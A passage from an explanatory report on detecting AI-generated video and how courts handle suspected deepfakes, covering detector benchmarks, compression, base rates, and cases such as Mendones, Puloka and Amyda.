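Developers train many detectors on thousands of real and generated clips to find artefacts, often in detail too fine for people to see. For example, generators build frames from smaller grids of numbers, which can leave faint repeating patterns. Some detectors pass each frame through part of a generator and measure how much the frame changes, because generated frames tend to change less than real ones.

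Some detectors look for physical inconsistencies. Shadows from one lamp should all point away from it, and a brick that falls from a five-metre roof should land after about one second. If the brick takes two seconds, someone may have slowed the video down, or the footage may be fake. Related detectors measure how the picture changes between frames and flag changes unlike those in real video.

Sensor noise can tie a recording to a particular camera. The pixels in a sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, and these differences stay much the same from frame to frame. Suppose one pixel always reads 0.5 percent too bright, while random noise varies by about 5 percent per frame. Averaging 400 frames of a plain wall reduces the random noise by a factor of 20 (the square root of 400) to 0.25 percent, so the fixed difference stands out. An examiner can compare the resulting pattern with the disputed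 video, but needs the camera or other footage from it. The method can't expose someone who films a generated video on a screen, because the recording will contain the camera's real sensor noise.

A watermark check looks for a hidden signal that an AI company adds to its model's output. Suppose the signal is 100 yes-or-no values. An unmarked video would match about 50 of them by chance, give or take 5, so a video that matches 80 almost certainly contains the watermark. That is strong evidence that the company's software produced or processed the video. But a real video could also contain the watermark if someone used the company's tool to sharpen it.

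### Why shared video is hard to test

Video compression discards fine detail because viewers rarely miss it. The software divides each frame into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from smooth to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. With a step size of 20, a broad pattern of strength 207 becomes 10.35, which rounds to 10 and plays back as 200. A faint, fine pattern of strength 6 becomes 0.3, which rounds to zero and disappears. If that fine pattern was the trace left by a generator, detection software can no longer find it.

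Low resolution has a similar effect. If neighbouring pixels are alternately a little too bright and a little too dark, halving the width of the picture averages each pair and removes the pattern.

Detectors can also fail on video from unfamiliar generators, because they learn the traces left by the models in their training data and a new model may leave different ones. Deepfake-Eval-2024, an earlier benchmark of fakes that had circulated online, exposed this weakness in both open-source and commercial detectors. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) recounts that the open-source detectors improved significantly after further training on similar material. Such training has to be repeated as new generators appear. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) therefore favours a few samples from as many generators as possible over millions from a handful. The benchmark's collection of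 more than 50,000 items, which WITNESS helped to create, was last updated in spring 2026, according to Microsoft.

### The newest benchmark

*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test of these weaknesses. Its benchmark contains 10,000 clips, about 70 percent of them fake. More than half of the source footage shows subjects such as crime, disasters, surveillance and war. To imitate reposting, the researchers compressed every clip between 1 and 20 times, using settings they measured on six platforms, including WhatsApp, TikTok and X.

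Of the 18 detectors tested, none caught more than 15 percent of the fakes when set to flag only 1 percent of genuine clips. The table shows results for four of them, first at their normal settings and then at the stricter one.

| Detector | What it examines | Fakes caught, normal setting | Genuine clips flagged, normal setting | Fakes caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | Fine detail | 11.9% | 0.5% | 14.1% |
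| Skyra-RL | Visible oddities, which it explains in words | 27.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| D3 | Changes between frames | 73.9% | 43.9% | 1.3% |
| FIRE | Changes after passing through a generator | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |

FIRE's perfect detection rate is worthless, because it called every clip fake.

Liu and colleagues also separated the effect of compression from that of new generators and subjects. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine clip. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. WaveRep scored 0.98 on an older benchmark and 0.93 on the new clips before compression, but fell almost to 0.5 within five rounds of compression. Skyra-RL fell from 0.74 on the older benchmark to 0.63 on the new clips before any compression. D3 was never very accurate, but compression barely affected it, and its AUC stayed near 0.69 throughout.

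D3's false alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points when real phone footage showed effects such as a lens moving in and out of focus or grain in low light. Detectors built on models that interpret both pictures and language did worse on certain subjects. One of them, Ivy-xDetector, caught about a third as large a share of fakes in scenes of war, crime and disaster as in other clips. Real footage of such events normally has poor picture quality and chaotic movement, so these features didn't make the fakes look suspicious.

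These results may understate how well detectors can work. The researchers tested only detectors with publicly available code, and a commercial laboratory might do better. Sixty percent of the clips also went through at least five rounds of compression, more than is likely for a video that a witness sends directly to an investigator. WaveRep scored 0.93 before compression, which suggests that a detector may still be useful on an original file and gives investigators another reason to ask for the phone that recorded it.

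*Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a new detector, whose average AUC stayed above 0.92 after fairly strong compression. But this was a single round of compression, and WaveRep's collapse shows why five would be a better test. A detector with a high AUC may also still catch few fakes when false alarms must be kept at 1 percent.

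Liang and colleagues found similar problems with their crisis videos. Seven older detectors had scored between 0.68 and 0.99 on public test sets, but averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on the new fakes. A second group of detectors caught an average of 46.0 percent of fakes, but only 1.4 percent after the researchers simulated the effects of sharing on social media.

They also tested fakes generated from a real picture, the technique probably used for the Evin clip. Detectors in the second group caught 70.5 percent of fakes made from text alone, 42.7 percent of those made from a real first frame, and 28.3 percent of those made from real first and last frames. Starting from a real photograph therefore helps a forger evade detection software as well as geolocation checks.

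Liu and colleagues showed 22 of their own clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. Overall, the viewers identified 44.5 percent of the fakes and mistook about a third of the real clips for fakes. The specialists did no better than the students, though their group was small. Unlike the participants in *The Authentication Illusion*, these viewers missed fakes more often than they rejected real footage, so neither error is consistently more common.

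### What the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force learned

WITNESS set up its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to give journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups access to forensic experts. anlen and Wojciak describe some of the force's cases. A deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president was easy to analyse because he faced the camera and spoke clearly, with no background noise. Most cases were harder. Detection tools were ineffective on a suspected AI video that seemed to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine, because the video's quality was so poor.

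Some material was unlike anything in the tools' training data. Detectors could not reach a conclusion about a recording from Sudan's civil war that sounded like a walkie-talkie conversation, because radio uses different frequencies from ordinary audio. In another Sudanese case, a tool could not process the local language. Dark skin and heavy compression hindered the analysis of a video of a Ghanaian politician. Experts also noted that popular detectors had been trained mainly on white faces and were more likely to label other faces as fake.

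In a different case from Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a real video of his speech as a deepfake. The force's experts judged it authentic but found it difficult to give evidence for this, because no mark proves a video is real in the way that a flaw can show one is fake.

Some free online tools also wrongly flagged a real video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar. In Mexico, journalists ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, including one that classified the original as manipulated. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine video can keep trying tools until one flags it. If five independent tools each wrongly flag 10 percent of genuine files, there is a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9^5) that at least one will flag a particular genuine file.

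WITNESS used this experience to write TRIED, which stands for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. It calls TRIED a benchmark, but it is a checklist rather than a set of test files. It asks developers whether their tool:

- works on the low-quality, reposted files that people actually encounter
- explains its results and limits
- is affordable and easy enough for its intended users
- performs equally well across languages, regions and skin colours
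- receives regular tests and updates, and is withdrawn when they stop
- fits into a wider process of verification

The checklist covers things that a single accuracy figure leaves out, such as whether a journalist can understand the result. But it sets no limit on the error rate, so a developer could answer most of its questions well and still sell a tool that is often wrong. It works best alongside measurements like those of Liu and colleagues. The checklist's advice still seems necessary, because developers build many deepfake checkers without involving journalists or the platforms' engineers, according to Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, which covers a workshop held in June 2026.

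### How many flagged clips are fake

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 clips, of which 50 are fake, and a detector correctly classifies 90 percent of each kind. It flags 45 of the fakes and 95 of the 950 genuine clips, so only 32 percent of the 140 flagged clips are fake.

The same calculation with the results from Liu and colleagues gives much worse figures in most cases:

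| Who or what does the flagging | Fakes flagged, out of 50 | Genuine clips flagged, out of 950 | Share of flagged clips that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that is right 90% of the time | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| WaveRep, set to 1% false alarms | 7.1 | 9.5 | 43% |
| D3, normal setting | 37 | 417 | 8% |
| People in the 22-clip survey | 22 | 314 | 7% |

If someone flagged clips at random, 5 percent of the flags would be correct, so flags from D3 and the human viewers add very little information. WaveRep's flags are more often correct, but it misses 43 of the 50 fakes. If it doesn't flag a clip, the chance that the clip is genuine rises only from 95 percent to 95.6 percent. A lawyer who told a court that such a detector had "cleared" a video would be seriously overstating the result.

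The chance that a flagged clip is fake also depends on how common fakes are among the clips tested. If half are fake, 90 percent of the clips flagged by the first detector are fake. If only 1 percent are, the figure falls to about 8 percent. Nobody knows the share of fakes for courts, but it seems to be low for now. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 931 judges (1.6 percent) had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. That percentage is of judges rather than exhibits, and some of the challenges may have been unfounded.

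Fakes should be more common among disputed videos than among video exhibits generally, as long as lawyers object only when they have a reason to. If defendants start calling every damaging video a deepfake, most disputed videos will be genuine, and so will a larger share of the videos that a detector flags as fake.

Cheng (2026) bases a model of authentication on similar reasoning about how much trust different kinds of evidence usually deserve. He argues that existing legal principles are more than sufficient for deepfakes, particularly as the public learns about them, and compares the problem to courts' unease about photographs a century ago. The experiments give some reason to doubt his argument, since people who become warier of fakes may also reject more genuine video.

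### What a court would need from a detector

A court that hears detector evidence should know how often the tool flags genuine clips and how often it misses fakes. Both rates should come from tests on clips like the exhibit, at the threshold the examiner used. The fakes in those tests should include output from generators that were available when the disputed clip appeared. In the University of Florida study, programs were up to 97 percent accurate on pictures of faces but no better than chance on videos, so the 97 percent figure would not help a court assess a dark, shaky clip that had passed through WhatsApp.

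Testing a tool on more genuine clips gives a more precise estimate of its false alarm rate. If a tool raises no false alarms on 300 comparable genuine clips, an examiner can be about 95 percent confident that its true false alarm rate is below 1 percent, because a tool with a 1 percent rate would produce that result only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300). With 30 clips, the examiner could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10 percent.

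The examiner should also avoid saying that a clip is "90 percent likely to be fake" when 90 percent is the tool's accuracy. It would be more accurate to say that the tool flags fakes nine times as often as genuine clips. The court can then combine this with other evidence, such as witness testimony or a location match. A raw confidence score is no substitute for this comparison, and fact-checkers often told WITNESS that such scores were hard to interpret.

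A useful explanation of a detector's result identifies the moment and the part of the picture that led to it. If a tool flags a car that vanishes behind a lamppost, jurors can look for themselves and the opposing expert can offer another explanation. A fluent paragraph from an AI model is less reassuring. Liang and colleagues found that the accuracy of Skyra, a detector that writes such explanations, fell to about 55 percent when they labelled the frames with numbers instead of times, even though the labels don't change the content of the video.

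The examiner should disclose every tool they tried, including any that gave conflicting results, along with the software versions and anything they did to the file before running them. Developers may resist giving more detail because forgers could use it to evade detection. anlen and Wojciak accept this concern and recommend publishing only general information about training data and methods. That is sensible for a public website, but a defendant facing prison needs more detail. A judge could let the defence's expert examine the tool under a confidentiality order.

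Many parties could not afford that expert. NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025) puts the cost of a digital forensic expert at from a few hundred dollars for hourly consulting to several thousand for a project, and more in high-profile cases. People who can't pay may have to rely on free online detectors like those that gave conflicting results in Mexico.

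## Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield: fabricated video offered as evidence

Judges can rarely pay for a forensic expert. On 9 September 2025, Judge Victoria Kolakowski of the Superior Court in Alameda County, California, ruled that two videos in a housing dispute were deepfakes. She reached that conclusion mostly by watching and listening to them. She wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine other exhibits she suspected.

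The plaintiffs, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, were suing the property company Cushman & Wakefield without a lawyer. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, which a judge may grant without a trial when the important facts are not in real dispute. Judges normally decide these motions from written statements and exhibits, so the other side cannot cross-examine witnesses in court. Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* lists nine exhibits that Kolakowski suspected someone had altered or created with generative AI. Two of them, 6A and 6C, were videos that supposedly showed a woman named Geri Haas giving her account.

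### What made the judge suspicious

The plaintiffs had also submitted exhibit 36, a video of Haas that seemed to show a real conversation, so Kolakowski could compare the other two videos with it. The woman in 6A and 6C looked somewhat like the woman in exhibit 36, but her accent, rhythm, gestures and word choice were very different. In extracts from the ruling reproduced by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the judge describes a monotone speaker who doesn't pause where one would expect and whose mouth doesn't match her words. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* adds that her face barely moves apart from the lips and an occasional blink, and that the same movements start again after an abrupt cut.

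The repetition is much harder to explain innocently than the other signs. A nervous person reading from a script can sound flat, and a badly processed file can put sound and picture out of step, but nobody makes exactly the same series of small movements twice. Kolakowski listed the looping picture among her reasons for suspicion, in a passage of the ruling quoted by EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence.

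A photograph from a Ring doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. The judge concluded that someone had added him to the picture.

At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them. Kolakowski took this as further reason for doubt. It is weak evidence by itself, since genuine witnesses also die, as Refaat Radwan did at Rafah. But it meant the court could not settle the matter by having those witnesses testify.

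On 11 July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions and submit sworn declarations about the exhibits. Based on its metadata, Exhibit 6A appeared to come from the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), the full version of Austin's article, quotes her objection that Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, did not arrive until iOS 18 and required at least an iPhone 15 Pro.

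Kolakowski's objection makes most sense as a reply to a suggestion that the phone's own AI features had made the video look artificial. It is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the video was fake. The phone and software version in the metadata are consistent, since an iPhone 6 Plus can't run anything newer than iOS 12. An old phone can also film a real person, or a screen playing a fake one. Kolakowski said she was assuming the metadata was true. If it was, Apple Intelligence could not explain the oddities; otherwise, the plaintiffs had another forgery to explain.

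### Why she ended the case

Kolakowski imposed a terminating sanction, the most severe penalty available to her in the lawsuit, rather than excluding the two videos and letting the case continue. According to Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?*, she dismissed the suit with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. In her July order, she had also asked why she should not refer them to the county's district attorney.

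The judge reasoned mainly that the plaintiffs had violated the trust of the court and the defendants so badly that they should not be able to continue their case, and that a lesser response would not deter others. She wanted the ruling to have an "appropriately chilling" effect on anyone thinking of using generative AI in court.

The argument about deterrence is sound. Suppose a plaintiff has a 30 percent chance of winning honestly and a 60 percent chance with a fake that nobody detects. If the court only excludes a detected fake, the plaintiff still has roughly a 30 percent chance, reduced somewhat by the judge's distrust, and so has little reason not to try. If the court dismisses the case instead, the fake improves the plaintiff's odds only if the chance of being caught is below 50 percent. Dismissal therefore does little to deter someone whose fake is unlikely to be detected.

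Mistaking a genuine video for a fake does more harm when the penalty is dismissal, because the party loses the whole claim rather than one exhibit. Viewers in experiments often mistook real clips for fakes, so a judge's impression of a video would be a poor basis for dismissal. Kolakowski had better grounds: a comparison video from the plaintiffs, a picture that repeated itself and a doctored photograph. She also gave the plaintiffs two months to respond.

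In May 2026 the rules committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts its proposals, said the exhibit was apparently "one of the worst deepfakes ever" and pointed out that the court had admitted it could not judge subtler ones. The plaintiffs filed their motion before video models could produce realistic synchronised speech. In a similar fake made today, the lip movements would probably match the words.

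It is unclear whether the plaintiffs appealed. The reporter's memorandum, written eight months after the ruling, mentions no appeal. Jeffrey writes in *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* that the judge dismissed the case a second time, which would fit a failed request to reconsider. His article also refers to allegations that lawyers presented the video, but the plaintiffs had no lawyers.

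### An informant's false recordings in Texas

False recordings got much further in a federal court in western Texas, where they led to the indictment of an innocent person. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, learned of the case from a judge who responded to its January 2026 survey about deepfakes. The center's summary of the case is in the agenda book for the May 2026 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

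An informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence. After the indictment, the government asked the court to dismiss the case without explaining why, so no judge ruled on whether the recordings were authentic. The details emerged in open court on 21 January 2026, when the informant was sentenced in *United States v. Hernandez* after pleading guilty to obstruction of justice.

Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The center's researchers describe the evidence only as "false" and "falsified", which would equally fit a staged scene, a conventional edit or a real recording of someone else. They also don't explain how the government discovered that it was false.

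The rules on authentication could not have prevented the indictment. A federal grand jury hears the prosecutor's evidence without the defence present, needs only probable cause to indict, and is not bound by the Federal Rules of Evidence, so nobody had to authenticate the recordings at that stage. Rule 901 would have applied at trial, but an informant who swore to having made the recordings would probably have met its low threshold. Before an indictment, protection therefore depends on investigators checking material from their own sources, since an informant may stand to gain money or a lighter sentence.

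Kolakowski's remedy would not have worked here either. A judge can punish a plaintiff who fabricates evidence by ending the lawsuit, and a civil defendant by entering judgment against them, but an informant has no claim to lose. The only serious deterrent is criminal prosecution, which requires someone to discover the forgery and prove who was responsible.

### The first trial under New Hampshire's deepfake law

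A New Hampshire law that took effect in January 2025 creates a crime for cases of this kind. Under the General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, someone whose illegal deepfake gets another person arrested commits a separate felony and must pay that person's legal costs. The first prosecution under the law concerned a much less harmful video, which nobody had offered as evidence.

Jaxen Cole, a motorcycle stunt rider with a large online following, posted footage from a police officer's body camera on 14 February 2025. According to The Laconia Daily Sun, a local newspaper, the officer asks Cole why he took off up a hill, then seems to call him "obviously the best" at what he does and to say he enjoys watching Cole's videos. The caption asked whether the officer would be Cole's valentine. Prosecutors said someone had digitally altered the officer's voice, and charged Cole with two felonies.

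To convict Cole, the state had to prove that he knowingly created, distributed or presented the video, that it showed an identifiable person, and that digital alteration made that person appear to say something he never said. It also had to prove that Cole's purpose was to embarrass, harass or defame the officer, or to harm him in another way the law lists. Satire and parody are exempt.

A jury found Cole not guilty in September 2026, Martin reported in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*. The alteration should have been the easiest element to prove, because the authentic body camera footage existed for comparison. Cole's purpose left more room for doubt. The prosecutor called the video humiliating and harassing, but the officer's fabricated words were compliments, and a juror could have seen the whole thing as a joke, though the jury's actual reasons are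 not known.

Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, treats the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated. This explanation is unlikely because the law defines a deepfake by digital alteration, and the state did not have to show that Cole used AI. The use of AI could have mattered only if Cole had claimed that a human impressionist supplied the voice, since the law exempts media that depends on impersonation without AI.

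Even undisputed use of AI doesn't guarantee a conviction. In June 2025 another New Hampshire jury acquitted Steven Kramer, a political consultant who admitted organising phone calls to voters that used an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that he was charged with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, which are different crimes from Cole's.

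### State v. Puloka: detail the camera never recorded

People also add false material to genuine footage without meaning to deceive anyone. In 2021 Joshua Puloka shot three people dead during a fight at a bar in Washington state. He said he had tried to calm things down and fired in self-defence, killing two bystanders by accident. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* (2024), a bystander recorded the shooting in a ten-second smartphone video. The defence wanted to call an expert whose opinion relied on an AI-enhanced version, as Quimbee's *State v. Puloka* explains.

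The software came from Topaz Labs, whose products are popular with film-makers. Washington courts admit a new scientific method only if the relevant experts generally accept it (the *Frye* test). According to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, Judge Leroy McCullough held in March 2024 that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted the software. Its success in the film industry didn't count. This seems right, because a film editor wants a picture that looks good and doesn't need to know whether each detail was really there.

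When software doubles a frame's width and height, it has to produce four pixels for every one the camera saved. One method, called nearest neighbour, copies each pixel into a block of four. The result is ugly, but anyone can see how little information it contains. Another method fills the gap between a pixel of brightness 100 and one of brightness 200 with a pixel of 150. This looks smoother, and any examiner can repeat the calculation.

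Developers typically train an AI enhancement model on pairs of blurred and sharp pictures until it learns what detail is usually missing. But many different sharp pictures become identical when they are shrunk. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 255, about 8.8 million different blocks of four pixels average exactly 100. Neighbouring pixels and frames rule out many of these, but rarely all except one. The model therefore produces a plausible picture, and may turn the dark smudge of a phone in a man's hand into a sharp image of a gun.

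Some programs also generate whole frames to make slow motion smoother. At 30 frames per second, a hand moving at three metres per second travels 10 centimetres between one frame and the next. A generated frame shows the hand somewhere between those two positions, on a path the camera did not record. In a self-defence case, the jury may have to decide from that movement whether a man was reaching for his waistband.

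Brightening and cropping don't create this problem. If an examiner multiplies every brightness value by 1.5, pixels of 40 and 60 become 60 and 90. Shapes become easier to see, but they were already in the file, and another examiner can check the result against the original. Cropping only removes things, though it can still mislead if it cuts out, for example, the punch that started a fight. In *United States v. Sheffler*, a federal case tried in Illinois in 2022, the parties argued over a "zoomed-in" clip made from video already in evidence. The Federal Judicial Center's researchers did not think this was the kind of manipulation that concerned the rules committee.

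McCullough wrote that the enhancement used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", as quoted by Gizmodo. He also thought it would muddle the eyewitness testimony. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, he found the video inadmissible under two of the state's evidence rules, one requiring expert evidence to be reliable and helpful, and the other concerning unfair prejudice. He feared a long trial within a trial about how the software worked. Casebriefsco's *State v. Puloka* appears to reproduce the ruling's findings, including that neither the defence's own expert nor the court could evaluate what the software had done.

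A lawyer could use McCullough's objection to opaque methods against almost any phone video, because modern phones merge several exposures, remove noise and sharpen edges before they save a picture, and the manufacturers don't publish all their methods. A narrower reason for the ruling is that the original clip existed and contained everything the camera had saved. Excluding the enhanced version kept no recorded information from the jury, though it may have made some of that information harder to see. That disadvantaged the defendant, who faced three murder charges.

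*Puloka* is a trial court decision, so other courts don't have to follow it, and there seems to be little later case law on AI enhancement. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*, from December 2025, still treats it as the landmark ruling and warns that most consumer enhancement tools have never been validated for forensic use. The practical danger may now be greatest when nobody discloses the enhancement, for example when a witness runs a dark clip through a free app and gives it to the police without thinking to mention it.

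### What exposed these recordings, and what would not have been exposed

In three of the four cases, people could compare the doubtful recording with a genuine one. Kolakowski had exhibit 36, authentic body camera footage existed in the New Hampshire case, and the lawyers in *Puloka* had the bystander's original clip. How the Texas recordings were discredited is not public. No use of detection software was reported in any of the four cases.

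Eyewitness video often has no similar recording to compare it with. A judge can compare two videos of Geri Haas, but only one person may have filmed an explosion. Other clips from the same phone could serve as a comparison, but a court can get them far more easily from a party to the case than from an anonymous account in a war zone.

The fakes that courts catch are also a misleading sample of the fakes that people submit. If litigants submitted 100 fabricated videos, 20 crude and 80 good, and courts caught 90 percent of the crude ones and 5 percent of the good ones, they would catch 22 fakes, 18 of them crude. Someone reading the rulings would conclude that forgers are incompetent, even though courts had missed 78 fakes, 76 of them good. These numbers are invented, and the real total may be tiny. But the shortage of rulings like *Mendones* is equally consistent with few fakes being submitted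 and with many good ones going undetected.

Even some disputes that people notice don't appear in rulings. Federal Judicial Center researchers could trace only four of the cases that judges mentioned in the survey. In one, the Texas case, the docket of the original prosecution has no decision about the recordings. In another, the researchers found no sign in the docket that anyone had disputed the evidence.

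## State v. Amyda: a genuine video alleged to be a deepfake

A woman in Iowa received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and her body, and identified the man as Max Amyda from a distinctive tattoo on his hand. Police never recovered the recording device and could not establish the file's history. Prosecutors charged Amyda with third-degree sexual abuse, and his lawyer argued that the video might be an AI fabrication.

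The trial judge admitted the video, and a jury convicted Amyda. The Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the conviction on 28 January 2026 (date from *Court of Appeals of Iowa*, Counsel Stack's list of that court's opinions). According to On Brief, a blog about Iowa's appellate courts, the Iowa Supreme Court heard the case on 9 September and affirmed unanimously a month later in an opinion by Justice Mansfield. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026), a technology lawyer's account of the ruling, explains the court's reasons.

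The Supreme Court had to decide only whether the trial judge was right to let the jury see the video, which is a much easier question than whether the video was genuine. The jury's verdict is the closest thing to a finding that it was real, but Brown describes the conviction as based only "in part" on the video.

### Why recognising the room and the tattoo was enough

Iowa's Rule 5.901 sets the same threshold as federal Rule 901(a), which requires enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that an item is what its proponent says it is. Hruska (2026) writes in the *Drake Law Review* that this burden is not high. Iowa's prosecutors claimed that the video showed Amyda abusing this woman, so they needed some evidence that she was the person asleep and that he was the man. Her testimony covered both. She could hardly be mistaken about her own body and bedroom. Her identification of Amyda was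 weaker because it relied on a hand, but the tattoo was distinctive.

Amyda's lawyer argued that this was the wrong kind of evidence, and that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or one who could explain how the recording was made. These are the two traditional ways to authenticate a photograph or film in American courts. In the first, the witness says that the picture shows what happened. In the second, often called the silent witness theory, the witness describes a system that records reliably. This second method is used for recordings that nobody watched being made, such as those from a bank's security camera.

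The prosecution could not use either one, because the woman had been asleep and, without the device, nobody could describe how it worked. But the Supreme Court held that the rule also allows circumstantial evidence, including a recording's distinctive characteristics and the circumstances around it. Courts have long authenticated unsigned letters this way. If a letter mentions a debt known only to its recipient and one other person, that is evidence that the other person wrote it.

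Requiring testimony from a witness to the filming would have been hard to defend. When someone films the abuse of a sleeping person, the offender may be the only such witness. He could then keep the video out of evidence by getting rid of his phone and staying silent, as the US Constitution entitles him to do. The same problem would arise with most perpetrators' footage of their own crimes.

Iowa's courts had already refused to set a stricter technical test for recordings. In *State v. Talley*, decided by the state's Court of Appeals in October 2024, the defendant objected that two Snapchat videos were "altered". According to the opinion, both were modified versions of a third video that was also in evidence, and a state investigator had testified about how they were changed. That is a stronger foundation than the one in *Amyda*, because anyone could compare the altered videos with their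 source.

### Why general talk of deepfakes did not count

Amyda's second objection relied on the best-evidence rule, which normally requires a party to produce the original to prove what a document or recording contains. The rule developed when people copied documents by hand and often made mistakes. Modern copies are usually exact, so Iowa's Rule 5.1003 lets a party use a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. The federal version also bars a duplicate when using it would be unfair.

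This matters for eyewitness video because almost all of it reaches court as a copy. A clip received in a message is already a duplicate, and probably a compressed one.

*State v. Manning*, another Iowa case, involved a copy of surveillance footage from a QuikTrip shop. According to the opinion, as reproduced by FindLaw, the footage survived because a police officer's body camera had captured it. The shop had sent a detective the wrong time stamps for the original, and he did not notice in time to get the right footage. Manning objected on the same two grounds as Amyda, authentication and best evidence, but he could point to a specific mistake and to footage that the police had failed to obtain.

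Amyda's lawyer pointed to well-known examples of deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged that convincing AI fabrications are a growing risk but held that speculation alone did not raise a genuine question.

The court's position follows from the fact that general news reports about deepfakes apply equally to every video, so they give a judge no reason to doubt one more than another. If these reports were enough to raise a genuine question about Amyda's video, they would raise one about every copied video in the state, and the exception to the rule on duplicates would apply to all of them.

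That argument depends on fabricated exhibits being rare. If one in 200 of the videos that prosecutors offer is fake, a judge who knows nothing else about a video should think there is a 0.5 percent chance that it is fake, which is a poor reason to exclude it. If one in three were fake, the judge would have good reason to worry before hearing anything about the case. The true figure is probably still low, but a court that repeats the reasoning in *Amyda* five years from now should check whether it still is.

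The best-evidence rule was also a poor fit for the objection, because it guards against differences between an original and its copy. If an AI model made this video, the original was as false as the copy. The original file would have been useful mainly for its metadata. Even a genuine question about authenticity might not have kept the video out. The federal rules, which Iowa's closely resemble, accept other evidence of a recording's contents when the original is lost or cannot be obtained, unless the party offering the evidence lost or destroyed the original in bad faith.

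### Whether a forger could have done it

A skilled forger could reproduce everything that the woman recognised. Generators can start from a photograph, as one probably did with the gate of Evin Prison, and a forger with pictures of her, her room and Amyda's hand could have combined them. Forgery is also less far-fetched here than it would be for a video of a traffic accident, because making sexual images of real people without their consent is one of the most frequent misuses of generative AI.

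Unlike the gate at Evin, which is on Google Street View, the features in the Iowa video came from several private sources: a bedroom, a particular set of clothes, a body and another person's hand. Recognising them does little to distinguish a genuine recording from a forgery by someone who had pictures of all four. It does rule out nearly everyone else as the source of a fake, including strangers and people who relabel old footage. For the video to be fake, someone with this access must also have had the skill and a reason to make it.

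That person might exist, because the people with the most access to a couple's private photographs, such as former partners and close friends, are also most likely to hold a grudge. The recognition evidence can't exclude them, and it all came from one witness. A second source that didn't depend on the picture would have helped far more than another recognised detail. If police could identify the sender, that person could have explained where the video came from. A messaging company's records might have shown which account first sent it and when.

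A prosecutor can also ask the witness which of the things she recognised had ever appeared in a photograph. A forger cannot copy a scar or a stain on the wall that they have never seen. An AI model used to fill in a part of the room outside the source photograph will produce something plausible, but the person who sleeps there will usually notice that it is wrong. A victim's recognition of details is therefore good evidence against AI fabrication if those details were never photographed, unlike a tattoo that appears in someone's holiday pictures.

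In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court gave more weight to the risk of forgery. The majority discounted furniture that matched the real room because a forger could have copied it. Taken alone, that reasoning would have excluded the Iowa video too. The two rulings are easier to reconcile on their facts, because the New York majority could point to a particular person who had held the files and had technical skills, while Amyda's lawyer named no one.

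Suppose he had named someone, such as a former partner of the victim who edited videos for a living and had sent her the clip. In New York, that might well have kept the video out. In Iowa, it might have raised a genuine question about the original, but the judge could still have found the woman's testimony sufficient under Rule 5.901 and let the jury choose between the two explanations. A draft federal rule would require more at that point from the party offering the video.

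### What a defendant without an expert could show

The Iowa court's approach is fair only if defendants can realistically produce evidence of manipulation. A forensic expert can cost thousands of dollars, and even an expert can often tell little from a compressed copy.

Some useful evidence costs little to obtain. A defendant can show the jury his hand, so that jurors can see whether the tattoo in the video differs from the real one in the position of a line or the shape of a letter. Small errors in lettering and fine patterns are typical of generated images. He can also look for the source photograph, as the German broadcaster DW did with the Evin clip. An old picture of the room with the same folds in the same sheet would seriously weaken the prosecution's case. If anything in the video shows when it was filmed, he can present evidence that he was somewhere else. His lawyer can subpoena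 the messaging company and ask the victim in cross-examination who had pictures of her room.

None of this would help much against a careful forgery. The defendant might also want to testify that the events never happened, but he would then face cross-examination about everything else.

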